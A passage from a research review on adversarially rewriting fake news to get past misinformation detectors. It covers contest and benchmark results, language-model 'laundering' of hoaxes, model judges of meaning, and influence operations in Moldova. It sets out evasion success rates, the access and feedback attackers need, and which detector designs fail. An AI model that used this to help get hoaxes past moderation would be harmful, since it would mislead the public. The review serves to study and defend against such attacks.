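*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, larger human check. It describes InCrediblAE, a contest in which six teams attacked misinformation detectors. The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score over fifteen combinations of task and detector. They also asked people to judge a sample, to find out where the automatic score went wrong.

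For this the organisers chose fact-checking, where small edits can change whether a claim is true, and a detector they had trained to resist attacks. They drew 100 successful rewrites at random from each team, which gave 600 pairs of original and rewrite. Two annotators, one from the participating teams and one from the organisers, judged whether each rewrite had kept the meaning, changed it or stopped making sense. A third settled disagreements.

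The first two annotators' agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would make two people agree on half the pairs, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed on about three-quarters. So even careful people with written definitions often disagreed about whether one short claim meant the same as another. The differences between teams were far too large for this to explain:

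| Place in the automatic ranking | Average BODEGA score in the contest | Semantic similarity in the setting that people checked | Successful rewrites that kept the meaning, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 96% |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 99% |

The human judges ranked the top two teams on the automatic leaderboard last and the bottom two first. The semantic similarity scores are at least as worrying. The second-placed team scored 0.84 and the last-placed team 0.89, but people judged that only 7 per cent of the second-placed team's rewrites had kept the meaning, compared with 99 per cent of the last-placed team's.

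The reversal is partly due to how the two rankings treat failed attempts. A failed attempt lowers a team's BODEGA average, and in the setting that people checked, the bottom two teams changed the verdict for only half and two-thirds of the texts, while the other four changed nearly all of them. The annotators saw only successful attempts, so failures did not affect the human ranking.

The organisers also found that the first-placed team had often altered key information such as times and places. The second-placed team had chosen new words to fit the surrounding sentence, regardless of the words they replaced. Such edits are short and read well, so they barely lower either similarity factor. But the annotators' instructions listed a changed year, person or place as an example of changed meaning, and the organisers illustrate this with a year changed from 1990 to 1991. *OpenFact at CheckThat!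 2024* (2024), the first-placed team's paper, reports that only about 15 per cent of the successful rewrites the team examined fully kept the meaning. It also notes that annotators judged each text as a whole, which the automatic score does not do.

The human figures therefore reflect a strict standard applied to the kind of text whose meaning is easiest to change. They should not be extended to propaganda or partisan news, where the earlier check found one large change in 40 rewrites. They may even be too low for the case that matters here, false claims rewritten to get past a detector. The contest counted any changed verdict as a success, including when the detector came to reject a true claim. A wrong year would usually make a true claim false, but a false claim would often remain just as misleading with another year in it. Nobody separated the two kinds of claim in the human results,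 so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Why annotators are not ordinary readers

The InCrediblAE annotators saw the original and the rewrite side by side, with the differences highlighted. Someone scrolling through a news feed sees only one version and doesn't know another exists. Highlighting makes an altered year obvious, so annotators will report changes that would never affect a reader's beliefs.

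Seeing the original can also make annotators too generous, because they know what a garbled word is supposed to be and may pass a text that would puzzle anyone else. A rewrite can also keep every claim and still fail because readers don't believe it. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge in their report on the contest that readers may refuse to engage with a message that looks distorted or artificial, and that their evaluation does not measure this.

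Dyrmishi and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary reading. They gave 378 people altered and unaltered reviews one at a time, and only later showed them an altered review next to its original. When participants saw each review by itself, they assigned the wrong sentiment to 28 per cent of the altered reviews and 11 per cent of the unaltered ones, so the alterations seem to account for about 17 percentage points. Results varied widely across the nine attack programs. For two of them, participants chose the right sentiment only 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50.

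The participants suspected that a computer had changed the text in 60 per cent of the altered reviews, so a text can fool a classifier and still make readers suspicious. But the questionnaire had told them beforehand that a program might have replaced some words, which made them more suspicious than ordinary readers. The reviews were also altered by word-swapping programs from 2022 or earlier, and current language models write much more natural prose. The rate for news rewritten by a current model could be very different.

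Some later researchers have gone back to human judges. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) had two annotators compare pairs of rewrites for meaning and naturalness, because the InCrediblAE results had shown that automatic measures match human judgement poorly.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so other researchers use language models to judge whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, used a panel of three models, which passed at least 99 per cent of the rewrites. However, two of the three had also written rewrites for the study, and he reports no human check of the panel's judgements.

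Model judges can do well on some questions. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two of them with human labels on 529 pairs of reviews in which an edit was meant to change what the text said about food or service. The better judge agreed with the human majority 92 per cent of the time on whether each aspect was the same in both texts, about as often as one human annotator agreed with the majority of the others. But when the researchers planted minor changes of fact, the judges still accepted 52 to 88 per cent of the edits. The acceptance rule was designed to allow small changes, and some of the planted ones were trivial. Such tolerance may be reasonable for reviews, but a study of hoaxes would need a rule for which facts may change.

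A high pass rate is hard to interpret without a test of this kind, because a judge that approved everything would give a pass rate of 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how often a judge's verdict stays the same after a harmless edit and how often it changes after an edit that should change it. Seven model judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators determined which edits should change the verdict. The judges were set to keep their verdicts after at least 90 per cent of harmless edits. They kept them after 94.5 per cent, but changed them after only 32 per cent of the edits that should have changed them.

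All seven judges were worse at noticing changes in a claim's strength than changes in its scope. They tended to notice when a claim about one river basin became a claim about all basins, but to miss the removal of a "may". Chen and colleagues tested edits that made claims firmer. If judges are equally insensitive to edits that weaken claims, a panel would often accept a rewrite in which a model had softened a hoax into a suspicion.

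Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to the question of whether a claim survives, since two sentences that make the same claim should each follow from the other. In the main test, the correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 72.0 per cent of items, and its best member managed 71.8 per cent alone. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

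Stronger models don't solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence.

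Model judges can be stricter than people. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) compared the two on 40 requests to make text more neutral and found the model judge stricter overall. It also found low kappa values for whether the rewrites preserved the content, because nearly all the rewrites scored high. When failures are this rare, kappa can be low even if the judges nearly always agree. For example, if two judges each reject 2 rewrites in 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96 per cent of the rewrites but have a kappa just below zero. Raw agreement is misleading too, because it looks excellent even though the judges never agree on a failure. Researchers who want to rely on model judges can plant rewrites with altered years or removed hedges and report how many the judges catch.

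## How often rewriting defeats detectors in experiments

Programs can make detectors change their verdicts on false stories. How often they do this while keeping the false claim intact depends mainly on what the detector examines and how many attempts the program gets. The experiments range from swapping single words to having a commercial language model rewrite a whole article, and most target detectors that classify stories by writing style.

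### Small edits with unlimited attempts

Przybyła and colleagues ran 256 experiments for BODEGA, one for each combination of four tasks, eight attack programs, four classifiers and two goals. Under the looser goal, an attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's decision in either direction, even if that meant flagging an accurate text as non-credible. Under the stricter goal, each attack started from a non-credible text that the classifier had correctly flagged. Seven of the eight programs edited words or characters and used the classifier's score to choose between versions.

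The table shows the best program's results on each task. The middle three columns are averages over the four classifiers under the looser goal, and the last column gives results for the stricter goal.

| Task | Verdicts changed | Semantic similarity | Versions tried per text | Best BODEGA score on correctly flagged texts, lowest to highest classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 90% | 0.63 | 910 | 0.31–0.61 |
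| Propaganda | 84% | 0.65 | 887 | 0.50–0.66 |
| Fact-checking | 83% | 0.72 | 153 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Rumours | 62% | 0.42 | 860 | 0.39–0.62 |

The scores in the last column set a minimum for the share of texts whose verdict changed. A text scores 0 if its verdict doesn't change and at most 1 if it does, so that share cannot be lower than the average score. For every pairing of task and classifier, some program therefore got at least 31 per cent of the correctly flagged texts past the classifier. In 11 of the 16 pairings, a program got at least half of them past it.

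Rumours look like the hardest task under the looser goal. Przybyła and colleagues suggest this is because a rumour thread contains many posts, each with some sign of its credibility, so a program must change more of them. But when the attacks started from correctly flagged rumours, the best score roughly doubled against three of the four classifiers. Rumours make up only a third of that dataset, so the classifiers may be biased towards "credible", which would make it easy to change the label of a flagged rumour. Nobody has tested this explanation. The low similarity also suggests that many of the rewritten threads no longer carried the same rumour. The hand check of the best rewrites found this in 8 of 20.

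Larger classifiers were usually more accurate but often no harder to attack. The smallest, a network with a million parameters, was the easiest to fool. But on three of the four tasks, the most robust classifier was BERT, a language model from 2018. Both versions of Google's newer Gemma were less robust on those tasks, although they are about six and twenty times the size of BERT. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27 per cent higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT. On the fourth task, partisan news, the larger Gemma was by far the most robust. Przybyła and colleagues leave the cause open, and even their largest classifier is small by current standards.

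The programs could also try unlimited versions of a text and received a numerical score for each. Long texts typically took hundreds or thousands of attempts, and the most exhaustive program tried about 2,600 versions of each rumour thread. Someone attacking a real platform's detector would usually get far less feedback.

The eighth program paraphrased whole sentences without consulting the classifier. It tried only about 12 versions of each text and still changed 82 per cent of the verdicts on partisan news, but its rewrites had a semantic similarity of 0.09, so hardly any of the original meaning was left. A few years ago, wholesale rewording was therefore quick but useless to someone trying to evade a detector. Current language models can reword an article and keep it readable, and the more recent experiments use them.

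### What a fall in F1 means

Most of the newer studies report a detector's F1 before and after rewriting. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged articles that really are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low. If a detector flags 80 of 100 fake articles and 20 real ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. Some researchers calculate F1 for the fake articles only. Others also calculate it for the real articles and average the two, which gives the macro-F1.

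Either version can fall because the detector misses more fake articles or because it flags more real ones. Only missed fakes help a misuser, so a lower F1 does not prove evasion. Even before any attack, BODEGA's propaganda classifiers had F1 scores of 0.49 to 0.68, so a good deal of propaganda would have passed without rewriting.

### Rewriting by general language models

Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested 17 detectors on about 10,500 COVID-19 news items before and after three language models reworded them. Every detector did worse on the reworded items, whichever model reworded them, but the drops were modest. Each detector's largest drop was between 3 and 7 points of F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100). The BERT detector, for example, fell from 93.0 to 87.7.

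Even these falls may overstate evasion. Pegasus, the model that lowered scores the most for 15 of the 17 detectors, also produced the rewrites least similar to the originals on an automatic measure, so some of them may have made different claims. GPT's rewrites were the most similar to the originals and lowered the detectors' scores by only 1 to 5 points. Das and Dodge also had the models reword the real items, so part of each fall may come from real news that the detectors wrongly flagged.

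Their other dataset consists of short statements by politicians, sorted into six grades of truthfulness. Rewording these statements raised a detector's F1 more than twice as often as it lowered it. But the detectors scored only 17 to 26 on the original statements, little better than guessing among six grades, so there was little performance for rewording to reduce.

Mehdiyev found larger effects with whole articles. He had three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each rewrite 1,000 fake political articles once, with no feedback from any detector. He kept the 906 articles whose false claim survived all three rewrites, according to his panel of model judges. He then tested how well four detectors could distinguish the rewritten articles from 906 real ones. Two of the detectors, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, are pretrained language models that he trained further on human-written news.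 The other two assign weights to words and pairs of words.

Because the real articles and the detectors stayed the same throughout, it is possible to work out roughly how many fakes each detector missed. Let *h* be the number of fake articles it caught and *a* the number of real articles it wrongly flagged. Then

F1 = 2*h* / (*h* + *a* + 906).

DeBERTa's F1 on the original articles was 0.985, which is possible only if *a* was about 27 or less. Its F1 on one model's rewrites was 0.738. With *a* between 0 and 27, *h* must have been between about 530 and 546, so DeBERTa missed 360 to 376 of the 906 rewritten fakes. It had missed at most 27 of the originals. The same calculation for the other detectors gives:

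| Detector | F1 on the originals | Lowest F1 after rewriting | Rewritten fakes missed in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.985 | 0.738 | 40–42% |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.857 | 23–25% |
| Word weights, logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.856 | 22–25% |
| Word weights, support vector machine | 0.996 | 0.936 | 11–12% |

This is much closer to evasion than BODEGA's flip rates are. All the articles started out fake, the rewriting models knew nothing about the detectors, and each had a single attempt. Every detector still caught more than half of the rewritten fakes.

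Mehdiyev does not say whether he kept the 906 originals out of the detectors' training data. If he didn't, the detectors' scores on the originals overstate their accuracy. The model judges may also have passed rewrites that softened the claim, in which case some of the "fakes" the detectors missed were closer to accurate.

Mehdiyev also concludes that the largest detector suffered most, but by his own figures DeBERTa is smaller than RoBERTa, with 304 million parameters against 355 million. His results do show that a simple detector can withstand rewriting better than a far more complex one. Simplicity alone does not protect a detector, though, since BODEGA's smallest classifier was also its weakest.

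### Why a detector trained on old partisan prose loses its cues

The fake articles in Mehdiyev's collection came from hyperpartisan American publishers in 2016 and 2017, and the real ones came from mainstream political reporting of the same years. A detector trained on such a collection only has to tell the two groups of publishers apart. It can do that very well by learning how each group writes, without learning anything about which claims are true.

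The two word-weighting detectors show how this happens. Leaving aside some details, each calculates a score

*s*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ *n*ⱼ(*x*),

where *n*ⱼ(*x*) measures how often word or phrase *j* occurs in the article, *w*ⱼ is the weight that training gives it, and *b* is a constant. A phrase gets a large weight if it helps to separate the two groups in many articles. An emphatic turn of phrase may appear in thousands of partisan articles, whereas the name at the centre of a particular hoax may appear in only a few. Much of the score therefore probably comes from style. If a language model keeps the name but drops the emphatic phrasing, it keeps the hoax and removes most of what the detector was measuring.

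The rewritten articles changed in this way. All three models cut exclamation marks by about half and used fewer words expressing certainty. But the overall amount of change did not predict the damage to detectors. The model that changed the style least did the most damage to two of the four detectors, and each model did the most damage to at least one. This would be expected if each detector relies on different cues, because a rewrite affects a detector's score only by changing cues that the detector uses.

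Style has never been a very good sign of falsehood. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which measures of style separated partisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real news with an F1 of only 0.46. It also cites a 2023 study in which detectors flagged machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news and mistook paraphrased real news for fake. Those detectors had apparently learned to associate a language model's style with fake news, so having a model rewrite a hoax would have made it easier to detect.

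### Changing the tone and keeping the facts

Rewriting can remove cues such as tone. In one COVID-19 item that Das and Dodge examined, a model had replaced a negative sentence about a hoax with an encouraging one about checking accuracy, and the BERT detector changed its classification. Their evidence that tone explains such changes consists mostly of single examples.

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, tested the effect of tone. They instructed a language model to make real articles more negative and fake ones more positive without changing the facts. On political articles, the macro-F1 of a RoBERTa detector fell by 21.5 points, from 81.3 to 59.8. Llama and Qwen, two language models that the researchers simply prompted for a verdict, lost only about 5 points each.

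The prompted models were not necessarily better detectors, because they started from lower scores. A detector that already misses most fake stories has few correct detections to lose when those stories are rewritten. On celebrity news, RoBERTa's macro-F1 after the change of tone was 58.0, still higher than Llama's 54.4 on the unaltered articles.

Tahmasebi and colleagues then had the model rewrite every article in a positive, a negative and a neutral tone, and recorded how Llama's verdict on each one changed. Their counts allow a direct calculation of how many correctly flagged fake stories got through:

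| Tone of the rewrite | Political articles that passed, of 22 correctly flagged | Celebrity stories that passed, of 267 correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4 (18%) | 26 (10%) |
| Negative | 2 (9%) | 34 (13%) |
| Neutral | 10 (45%) | 128 (48%) |

Llama tended to treat a neutral tone as a sign of real news, which makes some sense because news agencies aim for one. But it had missed 525 of the 792 fake celebrity stories before any rewriting. The neutral rewrites also led it to flag 62 of those missed stories, so the share it caught fell only from 34 to 25 per cent. Rewriting gave someone a good chance of getting a particular flagged story past the detector, but it made the platform's already poor overall detection rate only somewhat worse.

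The same neutral rewrites had the opposite effect on SheepDog, a detector that its developers had trained on restyled articles. On celebrity news, it flagged 96 per cent of the rewritten fake stories, so someone trying to get fake stories past it would have gained nothing from the rewriting. But it also flagged 93 per cent of the rewritten real stories, which would make it useless to a platform. Its macro-F1 fell from 77.1 to 39.6 as a result.

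A misinformation expert compared only 30 of these rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts. The negative rewrites did worst, with three of the ten changing facts, mostly because the model had altered quotations. These samples are small. Even if one neutral rewrite in four changed a fact, a sample of ten would contain no such errors about 6 per cent of the time.

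### Detectors that prompt a language model

Small prompted models don't seem to recognise familiar falsehoods reliably when the wording changes, although they can draw on stored knowledge that a style-based detector lacks. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three collections of fake and real news. In all nine combinations of model and collection, rewriting the style of the articles without changing the facts made the models much less accurate, and the strongest form of rewriting made them worse than random guessing.

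The detectors' confidence did not fall with their accuracy. If a platform lets a model decide the clear cases and sends only the doubtful ones to human moderators, a successfully rewritten hoax would probably never reach a moderator.

Larger and newer models do much better on at least some fake news. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) had language models write 6,798 fake articles. Some were entirely invented, while others mixed a falsehood into mostly accurate material or imitated a real news report. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, flagged about 10 to 29 per cent of the invented articles and at most 2.3 per cent of the articles that distorted true facts. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash on a higher reasoning setting, flagged 90 to 95 per cent of the invented articles and 61 to 78 per cent of the other articles.

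All of these articles were fluent and resembled news, so fluent prose alone no longer gets an invented story past the best detectors. Stories in which only a small part is false are still hard to detect. They are hard because of their content, and rewording a complete fabrication would not make it mostly true.

However, the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The benchmark contains only fake articles, so a model that called everything fake would score 100 per cent, and the newer models may score higher partly because they are more likely to label any news as fake. The articles are also new texts rather than reworded versions of stories that a detector had caught, so the results show how well detectors recognise machine-written falsehoods but don't measure evasion. No experiment described here has tested a prompted detector as strong as these on rewrites that keep the original claims.

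### Neutral rewording and rewording aimed at a classifier

A model's rewrite may evade a detector simply because it reads like a model's prose, or because the model has tailored it to that detector. The difference matters for judging misuse. If any rewording works, a misuser needs no special method, and an innocent summary of a hoax may also evade the detector.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, separated these effects using personal stories, some true and some invented. They trained a classifier that told the two apart with 78 per cent accuracy, then chose stories it had labelled correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, reworded these stories. The researchers also had Llama reword them without mentioning deception to it.

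| Rewording of invented stories | Share that the classifier then accepted as true |
|---|---|
| Llama, neutral rewording, one attempt | 35.4% |
| Llama, trying to make the story sound true, first attempt | 53.8% |
| Llama, same aim, up to ten attempts with feedback | 90.6% |
| People, same aim, up to ten attempts with feedback | 52.7% |

Neutral rewording alone got about a third of the invented stories past detection. Giving the model an aim added 18 percentage points on the first attempt, and further attempts with feedback added another 37. It isn't clear how much of the 37-point increase came from the feedback, because repeated attempts will raise the success rate even without it, and nobody tried ten neutral rewordings of the same story for comparison.

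The reverse task shows that much of the effect comes from the model's ordinary prose. When asked to make true stories sound invented, Llama succeeded with only 4.2 per cent of them, while people succeeded with 52.2 per cent. Pfründer and colleagues found that Llama's edits moved stories towards features associated with truthful accounts, whether the task was to make them sound true or invented.

After Llama's rewrites, the classifier accepted nearly all the stories as true, but it still tended to score the true ones better than the invented ones. Given a random pair of one true and one invented story, it would rank them correctly 77 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent before the rewrites. A stricter threshold would recover some of the lost detection, but only if a language model had also rewritten the true stories. Otherwise, the classifier would be ranking rewritten inventions against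 unaltered true stories, and the inventions would rank higher than they do here.

The figures for news could be quite different. A personal story about a breakfast with a niece makes no claim that anyone could look up, so the classifier could use only wording and plausible detail. The experiment also used only high-confidence stories, so some scores would have fallen after any change. Raters checked whether the meaning had survived by comparing each version with a three-sentence summary, which would not reveal a changed detail. The experiment is much stronger evidence about the relative effects of rewording, aim and repeated attempts than about how often fake news would pass.

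### When the detector checks evidence

An evidence-based detector should give the same verdict when a claim is reworded to sound calmer or more fluent. In BODEGA's fact-checking task, the best program changed 83 per cent of the verdicts, which seems to contradict this. But that figure includes true claims that the classifier rejected after the changes, and the programs could alter the evidence as well as the claim. Human checks also showed that such attacks often changed the claim's meaning.

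Rewriting can still defeat some of these systems. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports evasion rates of about 20 to 40 per cent on modern evidence-based systems and 97 per cent on an older one.

Ordinary rewording also causes errors, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes systems that often failed to connect an informal paraphrase of a scientific finding with the formal evidence about it, and classed the evidence as insufficient. The problem did not arise on two other benchmarks, where the claims were worded more like their sources. An evidence-based detector ignores style in principle, but it still has to identify the claim from its wording.

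Whether such a failure helps a misuser depends on how the platform treats claims marked "not enough evidence", a third verdict alongside "true" and "false". If the platform sends these claims to a human fact-checker, the rewording only delays the hoax, but if it publishes everything it cannot refute, the hoax is published.

None of these experiments tested detectors that use data on who shares a story and how it spreads. Rewording an article might affect these detectors indirectly, by changing how people respond to it.

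### How firmly the condition is met

Some rewritten hoaxes evade style-based detectors trained on older human-written news without a drastic change of meaning, which meets CEval's condition. Mehdiyev's results are the clearest evidence, and the work on tone and on smaller prompted models is consistent with them, even though the researchers used different data, detectors and rewriting models. This finding is among the firmest in the field.

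The share of rewritten fakes that evade detection is much less certain. In the worst cases in Mehdiyev's experiment, about 12 to 41 per cent evaded detection, depending on the detector, and his articles are nearly ten years old. He acknowledges that part of the fall in detection may reflect how much news writing has changed since the detectors' training data appeared. He also didn't test articles restyled by human editors, so it is unclear whether the detectors had trouble with language models in particular or with any unfamiliar style. The political test set that Tahmasebi and colleagues used has only 45 fake articles, so a single article changes the detection rate by over 2 percentage points.

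The labels are another weakness, because BODEGA's partisan-news articles are labelled by publisher, and Mehdiyev's fake articles also come from a particular group of publishers. Such publishers also print accurate stories, so when a detector accepts a calmly rewritten version of an accurate story from a partisan site, the experiment may record a successful evasion even though nobody has been deceived.

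The detectors also stayed fixed during the attacks. An operator who noticed that rewritten hoaxes were passing could train the detector on rewrites or change its threshold. The researchers gave the rewriting programs anything from one attempt to several thousand, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Wei and colleagues call for evaluations that take the attacker's budget into account. Averaging these results into a single rate makes no sense without a common budget.

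The condition is only partly met for evidence-based detectors. Most attempts against modern systems fail, and there is little evidence on how often they succeed. Neither the strongest prompted models nor detectors that rely on social context have been tested against rewrites that keep a false claim.

The news experiments also don't directly test CEval's claim that the major risk lies in counterfactual generation methods, because none of them used the specialised programs that CEval compared. The clearest evasions came from general-purpose language models that anyone can ask to reword an article.

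## From a missed classification to harm outside the laboratory

A rewritten hoax that passes a detector in an experiment hasn't yet misled anybody. Evasion does harm only if someone wants to rewrite a story that a detector would have stopped, the rewrite gets past that detector and the platform's other checks, and people then read it and believe it. A rough estimate of the damage from one rewritten story multiplies these steps together:

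extra people misled = *a* × *e* × *o* × *r* × *m*.

Here *a* is the probability that the detector would have stopped the original, *e* is the probability that the rewrite gets past the detector, and *o* is the probability that the rewrite then gets past the other checks. The number of people who see the story is *r*, and the share of them who come to believe it as a result is *m*. Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

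The experiments on news measure only *e*. In Mehdiyev's worst cases, *e* ranged from about 12 to 41 per cent, depending on the detector. The other factors are much less certain, and *r* varies far more. With invented values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.4 for *e*, 0.5 for *o* and 2 per cent for *m*, rewriting misleads two extra people if the story has 1,000 readers and 300 if it has 150,000. If no classifier examines the text, *a* is zero and rewriting misleads no extra readers, even if *e* is high.

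### Do campaigns reword their texts, and to get past what?

Influence campaigns are plausible users of automatic rewriting, because they repeat the same message thousands of times. One clear example is from Telegram in the months before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. OpenMinds, a company that studies online influence, examined 88 popular political and news channels and found 462 accounts that behaved like bots. These accounts posted 62,229 comments between 1 July and 15 September, or 12.8 per cent of all comments in the channels, according to the OpenMinds analysis reprinted in Kyiv Post. About 95 per cent of the bot comments were unique, and they were tailored to the posts they appeared under. Under a post about rain in the town of Comrat, bots wrote all 13 comments and tried to use the weather to criticise President Maia Sandu. According to Odessa Journal, the network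 had grown to 584 accounts by election day, and its comments were still almost all unique, though full of stock phrases.

Getting unique comments past a duplicate filter is different from evading a fake-news detector. A duplicate filter compares posts with one another. A simple one lists the pairs of neighbouring words in each post, then divides the number of pairs that two posts share by the total number of different pairs across both. "Council closes all nine city libraries" and "Council shuts all nine city libraries" share 3 of 7 pairs, a similarity of 0.43. A filter that acts only above 0.8 would not flag them as duplicates. A fake-news detector scores each headline separately and may well give both the same verdict, so a thousand unique comments could all get past the duplicate filter and still all be flagged by the detector.

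The 95 per cent figure doesn't establish that anyone was trying to avoid a duplicate filter, because a language model that writes a fresh comment for each post will produce unique text anyway. The comments were also new texts, not reworded versions of something a detector had flagged. The bots probably had no credibility classifier to evade, since they mostly posted in unmoderated channels. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports that Telegram consistently ignored Moldovan requests to remove harmful content.

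Other operators in Moldova took less trouble over wording. Moldpres' *Inauthentic social media content floods Moldovan citizens' feeds with messages of fear* describes an analysis of 36,338 comments that found thousands of copy-and-paste messages. *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports on a network with twelve message templates. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) describes activists who had a daily quota of posts or comments and were paid according to the links they submitted. If so many operators still copy text or pay people to write it, duplicate filters can't be stopping them all.

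AI companies sometimes see the instructions behind a post, which are better evidence of what an operator wanted than the post itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who generated articles about African politics and sometimes asked for text without em-dashes, in the style of a human journalist. Those changes only disguise the text's origin. In another operation, about a legal case in Argentina, some prompts asked for content that would meet Meta's guidelines. Of these cases, this comes closest to rewriting text to pass a platform's moderation. But Meta's guidelines also cover harassment, spam and much else, and OpenAI does not suggest that the user had a credibility classifier in mind.

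Operators think about detection, but mostly about the detection of their accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese team that had studied Facebook extensively. One of the team's working reports covered believable personas, backup accounts and ways to keep the accounts from looking coordinated. OpenAI does not list getting wording past a classifier among the team's concerns.

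### What an outsider can learn about a detector

The most systematic way to evade a detector is to try versions of a text until one passes, which requires some access to the detector. Researchers distinguish three levels of access. A person with full access has the model itself and can calculate how each word affects the score. A person with verdict-only access can submit a text and see the label, but knows nothing about how the model works. Partial access lies between the two.

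Przybyła and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has either full access to a social network's content filter or no knowledge of it. They rule out full access because platforms rarely share their models. But developers tend to build on the same few pretrained language models, so an outsider can often guess the general design. Przybyła and colleagues also expect classifiers built on the same model to share its weaknesses, which would let someone practise on one and attack another.

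BODEGA therefore gives the attacker partial access to the detector: its score for any text, a general description of its design, and its training data. The score is the most valuable of these. If changing a word lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80, the drop shows that the change helped, whereas the verdict alone stays "fake" until the score crosses the threshold.

Przybyła and colleagues concede that outsiders get much less than this in practice, because platforms disclose almost nothing about their automatic moderation. Regulation may change this. The European Union's Digital Services Act already obliges platforms to tell users when they remove or demote a post and to give reasons, so an outsider can at least learn of an unfavourable verdict. Elsewhere, someone may have to guess the verdict from how many people saw the post, which is a poor guide because most posts get few views anyway.

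Limits on posting make the search slow. In the Argentine operation, each fake account had to post 20 times a day. At that rate, one account would need 45 days to post the roughly 900 versions that the best BODEGA attack tried on each partisan article. By then the story would be stale, and the platform might have updated its model. Using 45 accounts would cut the time to a day, but many accounts posting versions of one article is a pattern platforms look for when detecting coordination. Posting limits offer less protection against rewording short texts, which takes far fewer attempts.

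None of this stops someone who rewrites a story once, as Mehdiyev's models did, and posts it. Secrecy and limits on attempts are a good defence against programs that search for a detector's weak points, but they do little when a detector classifies false stories as true because the prose is calm.

### What else a platform checks

Rewording leaves an account's behaviour unchanged. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Deploys AI Bots to Flood Telegram With Propaganda* describes one bot that published nearly 1,400 comments in a day, an average of one every 36 seconds. In Moldova, another account left 2,815 comments under one post, 2,620 of them unique. A program that counted comments could have caught either account without analysing their text. Telegram occasionally removes such accounts, but OpenMinds found that new ones kept appearing.

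Several researchers therefore want platforms to rely less on text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, argue that detection will have to identify how automated accounts act, because their operators will optimise posts to get past classifiers. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, also put detecting coordination ahead of moderating content. This would make a successful rewrite less useful, but operators can fake behaviour too. According to CEDEM's *How Information Warfare Approaches Have Evolved* (2025), bot networks have begun to keep human working hours. Wei and colleagues also collect experiments in which generated comments and faked engagement misled detectors that use social context.

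Human review is another check, but its value depends on how posts reach the reviewer. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using a classifier to choose which posts moderators read first, since people easily notice many of the odd edits that fool a model. But if a platform receives 10,000 doubtful posts a day and its moderators can read 500, they won't see a rewritten hoax ranked 501st or lower unless a reader reports it.

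It is harder to establish how much large platforms rely on text-only fake-news classifiers. Przybyła and colleagues give Google and Twitter as examples of automatic detection, but their source for Google is an announcement about spam and abuse in YouTube comments, not false news. More recent changes have reduced the role of automated judgement. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States and adopt community notes, which X already used. Users write these notes, which appear under a post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate them as helpful. Meta also said it would use automatic scanning mainly for illegal content and severe violations, and wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones.

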